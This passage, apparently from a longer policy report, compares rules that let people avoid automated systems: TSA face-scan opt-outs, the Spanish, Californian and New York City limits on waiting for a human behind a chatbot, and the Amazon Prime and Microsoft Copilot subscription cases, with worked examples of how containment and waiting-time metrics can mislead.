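The number of refusals is equally hard to interpret alone. Suppose 1 per cent of travellers refuse at each of three airports. At the first, officers tell everyone that the scan is optional and that refusing is just as quick, and most people don't mind being scanned. At the second, the sign saying the scan is optional is behind a pillar, so few travellers see it. At the third, travellers know they can refuse but have heard that it takes ten minutes. Telling the airports apart requires records of what travellers were told and how long each route took. Asking a random sample of travellers how long they thought refusing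 would take would also help.

### Airport rules in 2026

TSA now offers speed as a reason to accept face recognition. In March 2026, when airport queues were long, FOX 32 Chicago's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines* (2026) reported that the agency was bringing Touchless ID to 65 airports that spring. The expansion improves the AI route, but it also makes the human route worse if TSA moves officers out of ordinary lanes to run the new ones.

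People who sign up can still change their minds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) advised them in January to ask for "a standard ID check". In April the privacy group EPIC shared similar advice in *Travel and Leisure* (2026). Other border authorities give travellers less choice. The European Union's new entry system requires visitors from outside Europe to provide face scans and fingerprints on their first entry, according to AARP.

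Congress has considered turning TSA's policy into law. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act would let TSA use face recognition to confirm identities only if it told travellers that the photo was voluntary and treated those who refused no worse, according to Papers, Please! (2025), a civil liberties site. The U.S. Senate's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) would also require spoken announcements of the right to opt out as members of schemes such as PreCheck approach the ID check. In summer 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, postponed the committee's work on the bill at the last minute. He said members still had concerns about its scope and its effect on TSA's operations, Biometric Update reported.

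Without such a law, the right to refuse depends largely on the agency's own rules, which have become less clear. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, removed its directive on face recognition from its website without saying whether it still applied. A month earlier the department's inspector general had announced an audit of TSA's identity checks and biometric technology, according to a letter to Merkley from DHS OIG (2025). The auditors could ask TSA for records of refusals and waiting times at each checkpoint, if it keeps them.

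## Customer-service chatbots and laws that limit the wait for a human

Customers who want to speak to a person instead of a company's chatbot have usually depended on the company's goodwill, much as US air travellers can refuse a face scan because the agency that runs the checkpoint allows it. In the past year, Spain and California have passed laws that limit how long customers can be made to wait for a person. New York City has proposed a rule that would require companies to justify offering no way to reach one.

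### Why giving up can look like success

Companies often judge a customer-service bot by its containment, the share of contacts it ends without passing them to a human. Each contained contact saves an employee's time, so a higher share looks better. But Brinsa points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026) that a customer who closes the chat after a third irrelevant answer counts the same as one whose problem the bot solved. In *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, the software vendor Unless finds the same fault in a similar measure, the "deflection rate".

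Suppose 100 people contact a shop's bot. It solves the problem for 50 of them, 20 give up, and 30 ask for an employee, who helps them all. Containment, the share of people who never reach an employee, is 70 per cent, and 80 people get help. The shop then makes people answer three more questions before they can speak to an employee, and 10 of those 30 people give up. Containment rises to 80 per cent, but only 70 people get help.

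The measure also penalises a bot for handing over promptly. A bot that can't reverse a charge scores lower on containment if it transfers the customer within ten seconds to someone who can than if it keeps her talking until she leaves.

The damage depends on what customers need. New York City supports its rule by citing a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. Among customers who used a chatbot, returns and cancellations were resolved 58 per cent of the time, but billing disputes only 17 per cent. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so both figures are probably too low for today's best systems. Billing disputes may still be harder, because even a bot that understands the complaint can't refund money unless the company allows it.

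The problem was known before the current laws. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a report on banks' chatbots that customers could get stuck in "doom loops" of unhelpful automated answers, a phrase President Joe Biden later used. In 2025 two US senators proposed requiring call centres to disclose whether an agent was an AI and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Customer service chatbots* (2026) described the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) asked why the federal government was leaving the matter to the states.

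### Spain's three-minute rule

European Union law requires online sellers to give customers contact details for reaching them "quickly" and communicating "efficiently". According to Unless, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a chatbot can satisfy this requirement if it meets a certain condition. Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), goes further. It came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt.

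The law covers companies of any size that supply water, energy, postal services or passenger transport. Other companies that sell to consumers fall under it if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. These are its main rules on reaching a person:

- **No bot-only service (Article 8.1).** Companies may not use answering machines or similar systems as the only way to get help.
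- **A person on request (Article 8.2).** Any phone robot or chatbot must let the customer ask for a person from its main menu, at any moment from the start of the contact. The person has to answer in real time.
- **A time limit (Article 8.2).** Companies must meet 95 per cent of these requests, "on average", in under three minutes.
- **A second person (Article 8.3).** A customer who is unhappy with the first employee can ask for a supervisor or a quality department. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may contact her later the same working day.
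- **No cut-offs (Article 8.4).** Companies may not end a call because the customer has been waiting a long time.
- **Burden of proof (Article 4.7).** The company has to prove that it complied.

These rules would prohibit some of the practices described in earlier sections. A company that copied HMRC, which ended calls after 70 minutes on hold, would break Article 8.4. Recorded messages that send callers to a website and then hang up would break Article 10.3. That article sets the same target for answering the phone, 95 per cent of calls "on average" in under three minutes, and counts a call as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. A bot that picks up immediately can meet this target, but the second three-minute limit starts when the caller asks for a human.

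Long waits also seem harder to hide under the time limit than in the US Social Security Administration's average speed of answer. The 95 per cent refers to requests, so someone who hangs up in the queue should count as a failure instead of being left out of the figures. A callback an hour later should count as an hour's wait rather than zero, because the law defines personal service as a person answering in real time.

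The law's effect on people who deal with public offices is less clear. Article 2 extends it to central government, but under the preamble it covers public services only when the user is a customer, and another clause limits it to goods and services that people pay for. The law may therefore not help someone claiming a benefit.

Phone companies and banks follow their own sectors' rules first. The amended telecoms law lets operators use automatic answering as long as customers can eventually reach a person, and it gives customers no right to a supervisor. This is weaker than a right to reach a person at any moment, and phone companies are among the businesses people most often need to call.

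### What "95 per cent on average" permits

The phrase "on average" makes the Spanish time limit ambiguous. It could mean that, over the year, 95 of every 100 people who ask for a person must reach one in under three minutes. It could also mean that the average wait of the fastest 95 must be under three minutes. Two invented sets of 100 requests show the difference:

| Waits of 100 customers | Reached a person in under 3 minutes | Average for the fastest 95 | Average for all 100 |
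|---|---|---|---|
| 95 wait 2 minutes and 5 wait 90 minutes | 95% | 2.0 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 85 wait 30 seconds, 10 wait 24 minutes and 5 wait two hours | 85% | Just under 3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

The first company complies on either reading, although five of its customers spent an hour and a half on hold. The second complies only if the limit applies to the average wait. Its 85 quick answers then offset the ten 24-minute waits, and the five two-hour waits don't count.

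Even on the stricter reading, the slow 5 per cent can be concentrated in certain periods or types of problem. If requests came in at a steady rate, 5 per cent of a year's total would be about 18 days' worth. An airline that received that many during a week of storms, when passengers most need a person, could leave all those passengers on hold for hours and still meet the annual target if it answered everyone else promptly. Similarly, if 5 per cent of customers have disputes that only a small specialist team can handle, they could all wait for hours every time.

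A regulator could close most of these gaps by requiring companies to report their longest waits separately, by month and by type of request. The law authorises the government to issue detailed rules, which could also define "on average".

### Evaluation and audit

Spain's law makes companies measure their own performance. Under Article 21, they must have a documented system for evaluating their customer service every year, including waiting times. They must keep the documents for five years and publish them on their websites with the auditor's report. Article 22 requires an annual audit by an outside firm that Spain's national accreditation body has approved. Some smaller companies can do the evaluation and the audit every two years.

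The auditor must check that the error in each measurement is no more than 5 per cent of the true value. This tolerance matters little if the law limits the average wait, since a company that reported 180 seconds could have a true average of at most 189. It matters more if the law sets a minimum share of people who must get through in time. A company that reported the required 95 per cent could have a true share of 90.5 per cent (90.5 × 1.05 = 95), so almost twice as many customers as the law allows might have waited too long.

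An audit of this kind tests whether the company's figures are accurate. Spanish auditors, like Social Security's, could confirm a figure that is correct by the company's own definition but misleading, unless the detailed rules define what to count. They can at least compare that definition with a legal text, and the company must give them access to the people, places, equipment and data they need.

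The law also addresses a bias in satisfaction surveys. Article 18 bars a company from surveying a customer before it has resolved their query or complaint, so it can't collect a good score for a friendly greeting alone. Article 17 generally gives the company 15 working days to resolve the problem, and five days for billing disputes. Together, these rules make it harder for a company to meet the three-minute target by having someone pick up the phone and promise to look into the problem.

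Banks and insurers are exempt from the articles on evaluation, audits and penalties because financial supervisors already oversee them. For other companies, the amended consumer code treats breaches of customer-service duties as minor unless there are aggravating factors. The threat of a fine may therefore matter less than the burden of proof. If a customer complains that she waited 40 minutes, a company without reliable records will struggle to show that it met the target.

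### California's 15 minutes

California's AB 1609 applies from 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The signed text (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) prohibits them from presenting a chatbot as a human and requires them, during regular business hours, to offer customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service.

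Once a customer asks for a person, the business must make a "good faith effort" either to connect her to one within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. After she reaches someone, the business must try not to put her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

The business can schedule an appointment even if the customer wants to talk immediately. Someone who asks at 4pm on a Friday could get an appointment for 4pm on Monday. That may suit someone with a warranty question, but not someone whose card has stopped working at a petrol station. Pharmacies have a third option, which is to return the customer's call within one business hour.

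Several kinds of waiting and several kinds of business fall outside the limits:

- **Time before the request.** The 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person. If she spends 25 minutes with the bot before asking, and then an hour on hold in four spells of 15 minutes, she has lost 85 minutes without the business exceeding any limit.
- **Free services.** The law defines services as ones that customers pay for. It excludes "services or parts of services" with a free option that people can upgrade. This probably means that only the free version is exempt, but a company could argue that offering a free version exempts the whole service, including for subscribers who pay.
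- **Hospitals.** The exemption covers appointments, billing and insurance as well as medical care.
- **Other businesses.** Credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. Public agencies are not private businesses, so a benefits office is outside the law too.
- **Written messages and voicemail.** The 15-minute limit does not apply to email, web forms or voicemail.

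A business that misses the limits also has a defence if it designed "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" to achieve compliance, which the law treats as a good-faith effort. Unforeseen circumstances, emergencies and computer outages excuse a missed limit too.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't define a violation. If each customer who waited too long counts as a violation, 1,000 such customers could cost a company almost $10 million. If a badly run phone line counts as a single violation, the maximum for a first violation is $5,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

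The text does not require a business to log or publish its waiting times. A prosecutor might therefore have to start from customers' complaints, which would show that some people had waited a long time, but not how many or what the company had tried to do about it. Customers who gave up on the bot without asking for a person would have no breach to report. In Spain, the same company would have to keep audited figures and prove that it had complied.

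This difference also affects whether pressure to use a bot counts as coercion on Wertheimer's test, which compares a person's situation with what she has a right to. A Spanish customer now has a right to speak to a person on request, so a company that lets its queue grow to push her towards its bot leaves her worse off than she has a right to be. A Californian customer has a weaker claim, because the company only has to try to connect her, and she can't sue if it doesn't try.

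### How the Californian bill became weaker

In March 2026 the bill contained firmer duties. Business groups complained that it would even have forced online platforms to offer phone support. By the time of a hearing on 16 April, legislators had amended it to require only a good-faith effort, a change that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) described as "significantly reducing the compliance burden". Later amendments removed several other protections:

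| | April 2026 | June 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the 15 minutes if a bot answers the phone | When the customer rings | When she asks for a person | When she asks for a person |
| Who can choose an appointment instead | The customer | The business | The business |
| Estimate of the wait | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Way to ask for a person | "Clear and conspicuous" | "Simple, clear, and conspicuous" | "Simple" |
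| Hospitals | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The most important change is when the 15 minutes start. Under the April version, a phone bot that kept a caller busy for 25 minutes would have used up the company's 15 minutes. Under the final law, the company has no legal reason to keep the caller's time with the bot short, and it has a reason to lengthen it if it wants a higher containment rate.

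With "clear and conspicuous" removed, a business complies if customers can reach a person through "commonly understood" commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A bot that transfers anyone who says "agent" would pass, even if it never tells customers they can say it. This favours people who already know to say it.

Some amendments made the law stricter for businesses. The April version applied only to companies that used a customer-service chatbot, but the final law also covers large companies that don't. Legislators also removed an exemption for cases in which strict time limits might lead to more fraud, which companies could have interpreted to cover almost any call about an account.

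### New York City's presumption

New York City's rule is still a proposal. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published it on 20 October 2026, and the city had not adopted it when a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen discussed it in an article of 4 November (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city drew on research by a campaign group and Columbia Law School, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

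The proposal requires automated systems to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner", but sets no limit in minutes. A company that uses an automated system and offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to have committed a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice. The company could try to rebut this presumption by showing that its service was acceptable, but the city would not first have to prove that the bot had failed anyone.

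Brinsa's summary of the draft sets out what a company would have to do:

- **Disclosure:** it must tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. This applies to old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI.
- **A single step to a person:** an instruction such as "Press 0" or "say agent" must put the customer in a queue and give her an estimated wait.
- **Alternatives when staff are unavailable or the queue is unreasonably long:** the company can instead give the hours when staff are working, a phone number, a live chat, a contact form, a text line or an email address. It can also take a message and promise a callback within a stated time.
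- **No loops:** if it promises customer service, it must not repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers.

Unlike the two time limits, the rule against loops covers the quality of the bot's own answers. But the list of alternatives weakens the right to reach a person, because a company with too few staff could say that its queue was unreasonably long and give customers an email address instead. The strength of that right would depend largely on whether the city treated a permanently long queue as an excuse or as a breach of the duty to provide timely help.

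Some people would be satisfied with one of the alternatives to speaking with a person. An anonymous New Yorker told the city about a caller who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes before being able to leave a message about a prescription. The caller wanted only voicemail and didn't ask to speak to a person.

The proposal also goes further than the other two laws in checking containment. At least once a year, a company would have to count how many automated contacts it resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

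Suppose two companies each report that their bots resolved 70 of 100 contacts. At the first, five of the 100 contacts came from people who had used the bot in the previous three days, and at the second, 30 did. The second company's bot is probably failing many of the people whose problems it reportedly resolved. Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure, because some people return with a new question, some wait a week before trying again, and some never return even though their problem wasn't solved. A company could therefore reduce its repeat contacts either by solving more problems or by making its bot so frustrating that customers give up. Calling a sample of customers a week later would help show which had happened.

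The required records would distinguish between people who reached an employee, those who joined a queue and those who received an alternative. Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, notes that the records would not show whether the employee fixed the problem or whether the company made the promised callback.

Companies that broke the rule would have to compensate customers and pay fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for repeat offenders. A separate clause would stop businesses from using their reliance on a technology as a defence under any law the department enforces.

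### The arguments over time limits

In the California Senate, 22 industry groups opposed the bill, including associations of banks, insurers and technology companies. Nine of the ten organisations that supported it represented workers. The sponsor, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, wanted to protect call-centre jobs as well as customers. Both sides had money at stake, so their claims about what customers want need some checking.

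Industry's most general objection was that one rule can't suit very different services. InternetWorks, a group of online companies, complained that the bill treated free apps, paid subscriptions and online marketplaces alike. The objection has some force, since a delay that merely annoys someone asking about a film subscription could be serious for someone locked out of a bank account. But by the time the Senate committee quoted it in June, the bill had already excluded free services. The law also applies only to very large companies, and it lets those that have never offered phone support use other channels.

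A stronger objection is the cost of handling busy periods. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill ignored how customer service works in practice and would impose massive costs. A simple example shows why a short limit can be expensive. Suppose a company gets 300 calls between 9am and 10am and 100 an hour for the rest of an eight-hour day. Each call takes ten minutes, so an adviser can handle six an hour. If calls arrive evenly, nobody hangs up and all advisers work the full day, the waits are roughly as follows:

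| Advisers | Longest wait | Total time callers spend waiting | Extra paid hours compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 minutes | 300 hours | – |
| 40 | 15 minutes | 43 hours | 120 |
| 48 | 2.5 minutes | 6 hours | 64 |

After 10am the company needs only 17 advisers to keep up with new calls, so many of the 48 would have little to do. But the example also supports the customers' side. Going from 25 advisers to 40 adds 120 paid hours and saves callers 257 unpaid ones. Going from 40 to 48 adds another 64 paid hours and saves callers only 37. If an hour of a caller's time is worth as much as an adviser's, the 15-minute limit is worthwhile here, but tightening it to three minutes isn't. The result would change if the company could bring in extra staff for the first hour alone, or if the callers had urgent problems.

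Appointments are another way to deal with a peak. With 25 advisers, 150 people would still be waiting at 10am. The company could offer them appointments later in the day without hiring anyone, and the callers could do other things until then. California's final law allows this, which addresses much of the complaint about cost. The appointment has to be for a specific time, unlike Social Security's callbacks. But a company can use appointments every day, not just when it is unusually busy.

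Opponents also argued that time limits would make advisers rush. The Chamber warned of mistakes, stress and weaker data security, and InternetWorks said staff would put speed ahead of solving the problem. This is plausible, and Social Security's reassigned staff raised a similar worry. But the limits apply only to waiting time, so a company that hires enough people can meet them without shortening calls. One that hires too few may well rush its staff, which is a reason to measure repeat contacts and unresolved problems alongside waits.

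InternetWorks added that the bill would discourage companies from offering useful AI, because providing a chatbot to a few users could trigger a duty to offer human support to everyone. This objection no longer applied to the bill in June, when the duty covered large companies whether or not they had a chatbot. A company that removed its chatbot would still have to provide human support, and its staff would have more calls to answer.

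In reply to industry, the Senate committee said of generative AI chatbots that "everybody hates them", and stressed that the bill did not ban them. Its evidence for the dislike was fairly weak, including one company's survey in which most consumers said they would wait at least a minute to avoid an AI assistant. The Assembly committee cited a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88 per cent of respondents preferred to talk to a human, while 35 per cent said that chatbots solved their problems effectively. People's answers may reflect older and worse chatbots than today's.

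Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took the opposite view in July 2025, in remarks that the Senate committee quoted. He said that AI customer service could already do everything a human agent could, and made no mistakes. If he is right, few customers will need a person, and a company with a good bot will meet a 15-minute limit cheaply. In the example above, a bot that settled two-thirds of the calls in the first hour would leave 100 calls, which 17 advisers could answer without a queue. The limit would still cost something if many people insisted on a human even when the bot could help them. It would cost the most at companies whose bots leave many problems unsolved, where customers most need to reach a person.

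## Hidden options in subscription menus: Amazon Prime and Microsoft 365 Copilot

A company can make a subscription option hard to reach without making customers wait, because it decides how many web pages they must click through, what each button says and whether they learn that the option exists. Regulators have taken two such cases to court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video streaming. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over an Office plan that left out the AI assistant Copilot, because subscribers could find the plan only by starting to cancel. The Amazon case did not involve AI, but it is useful because Amazon had tested different designs on its customers and recorded what they did.

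### Six clicks to leave Prime

Amazon launched its online cancellation process in 2016 and called it "Iliad" internally. Joining Prime took one or two clicks, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). Leaving took at least six on a computer and eight on a phone. On a computer, the shortest path through Amazon's menus was:

| Page | What the subscriber saw | What she had to click |
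|---|---|---|
| Amazon's website | An account menu with "Prime Membership" as the eleventh item in its third column | "Prime Membership" |
| Prime account page | A button that opened a menu with three choices: share benefits, get a reminder before renewal, or end membership | "Manage Membership", then "End Membership" |
| First Iliad page | A summary of the Prime services she had used, with links to deals, films and music | "Continue to Cancel" |
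| Second Iliad page | Offers of annual payment and of discounts for students and people on government assistance | "Continue to Cancel" again |
| Third Iliad page | Five choices: get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date, or end it now | "End Now" |

The first two Iliad pages also had buttons to keep the membership and to get a reminder. Clicking either button, or a link to a deal or a film, ended the cancellation process and left the membership active.

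The FTC stressed that only one of the five final choices ended the membership immediately. But the law at issue, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, and two of the five choices stopped them: ending the membership immediately and ending it on the next billing date.

The wording of the buttons may have mattered more than their number. For years, the button on the first Iliad page had labels such as "Cancel My Benefits", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025). Amazon changed it to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers didn't get the new label until October 2022. Before then, a subscriber could click "End Membership" and "Cancel My Benefits", close the page and still be charged. In December 2020, Amazon employees told an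 executive responsible for Prime that some customers were leaving the process because they wrongly believed they had finished.

Measuring only time can understate the friction. Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, told the jury that cancelling took about 40 seconds before a redesign in 2023 and 21 to 24 seconds afterwards, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. If those figures cover only completed cancellations, they leave out subscribers who gave up, just as Social Security's average waiting time left out callers who gave up. A subscriber who closes the page too early loses hardly any time, but loses almost $180 by paying $14.99 a month for another year.

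### What Amazon knew about Iliad

Iliad's goal was to improve Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel", according to an internal document that the court quoted. The FTC said Amazon measured its success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Amazon introduced the process, according to leaked documents first reported by Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) reports that a senior executive received a memo in November 2019 about customers who had "struggled with the process (how, where, and when)". In early 2021 Prime staff asked in another memo how easy cancelling should be, and whether some customers should get a shorter path than others.

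An FTC official said Amazon's data showed that tens of millions of people had abandoned the cancellation process midway, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over 'duping' Prime members*. That number doesn't show how many gave up because cancelling was too difficult, since a cancellation page can also persuade people to stay. For example, someone who learned there that she could pay $139 a year instead of $14.99 a month might have stayed and saved about $41 a year.

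The court mentioned better evidence of what had happened to people who failed to cancel. Many of them used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, and the FTC had evidence that such customers had, for example, gone to another page without clicking a button to keep their membership. A subscriber persuaded by the offers would probably have clicked the button and then used the service. This test can still miss people who failed to cancel but kept ordering with free delivery because they were paying for it anyway.

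Amazon presented its own studies, in which consumers could readily find, understand and complete Iliad, its online cancellation process. It also argued that the process resembled those of other online subscriptions. Customers could also cancel by phone or online chat, and Amazon argued that the law required only one simple method. The FTC replied that Amazon had told its customer-service staff to encourage people to use Iliad.

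### Why a company's own tests matter

In the most revealing tests in the case, Amazon showed clearer Prime sign-up pages to a small share of its American customers in 2018. The text on one button changed from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and the option to refuse became a plain "No Thanks". The pages also showed the price and the automatic renewal outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, so Prime's managers abandoned the changes.

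Some employees kept pressing for clearer pages. At a meeting in 2019, one executive suggested making it as easy to refuse Prime as to join it, an idea he called "scary". Another told staff to improve the pages only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020 Amazon introduced clearer pages across the United States. By November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to restore the old design. This is the FTC's account of the documents, and Kaba told the jury that the agency had "cherry-picked" them.

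Tests like these are usually the best evidence of what friction does. An outsider can count the clicks but can't know what customers would have done with fewer. A company can show two designs to randomly chosen groups in the same week, so any large difference between the groups' behavior comes from the design. The groups can be big enough to reveal small effects. The customers are also making real choices with their own money, and the company can see what they do for months afterwards.

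A difference in sign-ups doesn't by itself show why people joined. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see each version of a sign-up page, and 100 join on the old page but only 80 on the clearer one. About 20 of the 100 sign-ups depended on the old design, but some of those 20 people may have joined knowingly because the bright button caught their eye, rather than by accident. If many of the people who joined on the old page never used the service and cancelled once they noticed the charge, accidents would be the more likely explanation.

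For cancellation, a test with three groups would separate persuasion from friction:

| What people see after clicking "End Membership" | Complete the cancellation (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| One page with a button to cancel | 90 in 100 |
| One page with the same button and the offers | 80 in 100 |
| Three pages with the offers, as in Iliad | 60 in 100 |

Here the offers would persuade 10 people to stay, and the extra pages would keep another 20 who still wanted to leave after seeing the offers. Only the second effect is sludge. The 14 per cent fall in Amazon's cancellations combines the two effects. The figure also comes from comparing two periods, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the fall.

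A company chooses what to test, and outsiders may struggle to get the results. The FTC first demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. A year later it had fewer than 9,000 documents, from a search covering eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant ones. The agency realised how much was missing only when Business Insider published leaked material. The FTC also accused Amazon of marking documents as legally privileged when they contained no legal advice. Most of the percentages in the public version of the complaint are blacked out, including the share of people who entered Iliad and did not cancel, so the direction of the effects is much clearer than their size.

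### The settlement

On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left the jury to decide whether Iliad was "simple", because both sides had evidence that a reasonable jury could accept. The two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), so no court has ruled on whether six clicks and three requests for confirmation were too many.

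Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. The total equals about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which the FTC put at $25 billion a year. Some customers would automatically get up to $51 each, and Amazon had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million others who may have been affected by its practices, including the cancellation process (FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*). The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* covers the six years to June 2025.

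Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button for refusing Prime and make cancelling similar to signing up, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Under the order, cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming", but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what those words require. A maximum number of clicks would be easier to check, although it would not have prevented a misleading label such as "Cancel My Benefits".

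Amazon did not admit the FTC's allegations. It said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also said the order largely matched the processes it had used for several years (California Insider, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*). This is partly true of cancellation, since Amazon had cut Iliad from three pages to two in early 2023. But it did so under pressure from regulators, and the FTC complained later that year that cancelling still took five clicks on a computer.

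### Friction tested against price

Companies rarely publish their own tests of "dark patterns", interface designs that confuse or manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz, reports two experiments that measured the effect of these designs.

In the first experiment, a broadly representative sample of American adults took an online survey about privacy. At the end, they read that they had a new identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan was fictitious, but the participants did not know that. Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly varied the price and the work involved in refusing:

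| Design | What it took to refuse | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Choose "Decline" instead of "Accept" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Choose "Other options" over a recommended "Accept", then state that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do all that, then sit through pages about identity theft with a countdown on each, then answer a confusingly worded question | 41.9% |

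The mild design more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive one almost quadrupled it. Some people quit the survey during the aggressive version. Counting them as refusals lowers that version's acceptance rate to about 37 per cent, still more than three times the neutral rate.

Tripling the price made no significant difference to how many people accepted. The second experiment used a wider gap, $8.99 against $38.99 a month, and price again had little effect. It also tested individual tactics, of which hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective. Luguri and Strahilevitz concluded that the design, not the price, drove people's decisions.

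This is direct evidence that a few extra screens can matter more than a large difference in price, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to price in general. In the first experiment, payment wasn't due for six months, and people may have planned to cancel before then. Some may not have noticed the price. The result therefore applies better to free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, including Prime's, than to subscriptions that people have to pay for at once.

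Participants who saw the aggressive design were angrier afterwards, but those who saw the mild design were not. Complaints may therefore be a poor measure of how well mild manipulation works. The mild design also had more effect on less educated people. Similarly, after the Social Security office closures, applications fell most among people who had not finished high school.

### The plan without Copilot

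In the Australian case, the hidden option was the one without AI. Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel and other Office programs. In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised their prices. It also created "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and the old price. Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers* gives the annual prices before and after the change:

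| Plan | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 (46%) |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 (29%) |

Microsoft told subscribers with auto-renewing plans, in two emails and a blog post, that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, according to The Nightly's *ACCC sues Microsoft Australia*. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued in October 2025. Its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers by not mentioning the Classic plans.

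To find the Classic plan, subscribers had to open the subscriptions section of their account and click "Cancel subscription", which led to a page offering the plan (NE Herald, *Australia's ACCC sues Microsoft for allegedly misleading 2.7 million customers*). An auditor who counted clicks would have found little wrong with this. But unlike Amazon's subscribers, who knew they wanted to cancel and had to work out how, Microsoft's subscribers had no reason to look for a plan they had never heard of, and could find it only by starting to cancel software they wanted to keep. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that many people would not cancel lightly because the Office programs were essential to them and had few substitutes (Verdict).

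Microsoft and Amazon both used offers on their cancellation pages to keep people who were about to leave, though the Classic plan that Microsoft offered may have been what many of its subscribers wanted. Banning such offers would have shortened Amazon's cancellation process, but it would also have removed the Classic plan from the only place Microsoft showed it. A ban would need to be paired with a requirement to list every available plan in the renewal notice.

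### Price and concealment

The higher price and the concealment pushed people in opposite directions. On its own, a higher price discourages people from choosing Copilot. Hiding the Classic plan made Copilot look like the only way to keep Office. Three invented subscribers to the Personal plan show how the two interact:

| Yearly value to the subscriber | If she knows about Classic | If she doesn't | Her loss from not knowing |
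|---|---|---|---|
| Office A$200, Copilot A$80 | Pays for Copilot | Pays for Copilot | None |
| Office A$200, Copilot A$10 | Takes Classic | Pays for Copilot | A$40 |
| Office A$130, Copilot A$10 | Takes Classic | Cancels | A$21 |

The first subscriber pays an extra A$50 for something worth more than that to her. Because Microsoft concealed Classic, the second ends up on the AI plan and the third leaves Microsoft. If Copilot had cost nothing extra, the second and third would have lost no money by not knowing about Classic. If Microsoft had listed Classic in its emails, both could have avoided the increase.

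One annual renewal would cost all 2.7 million subscribers at most A$108 million to A$135 million extra in total, at A$40 to A$50 each. The loss from hiding the Classic plan was certainly smaller, because some people wanted Copilot and others cancelled or found the Classic plan.

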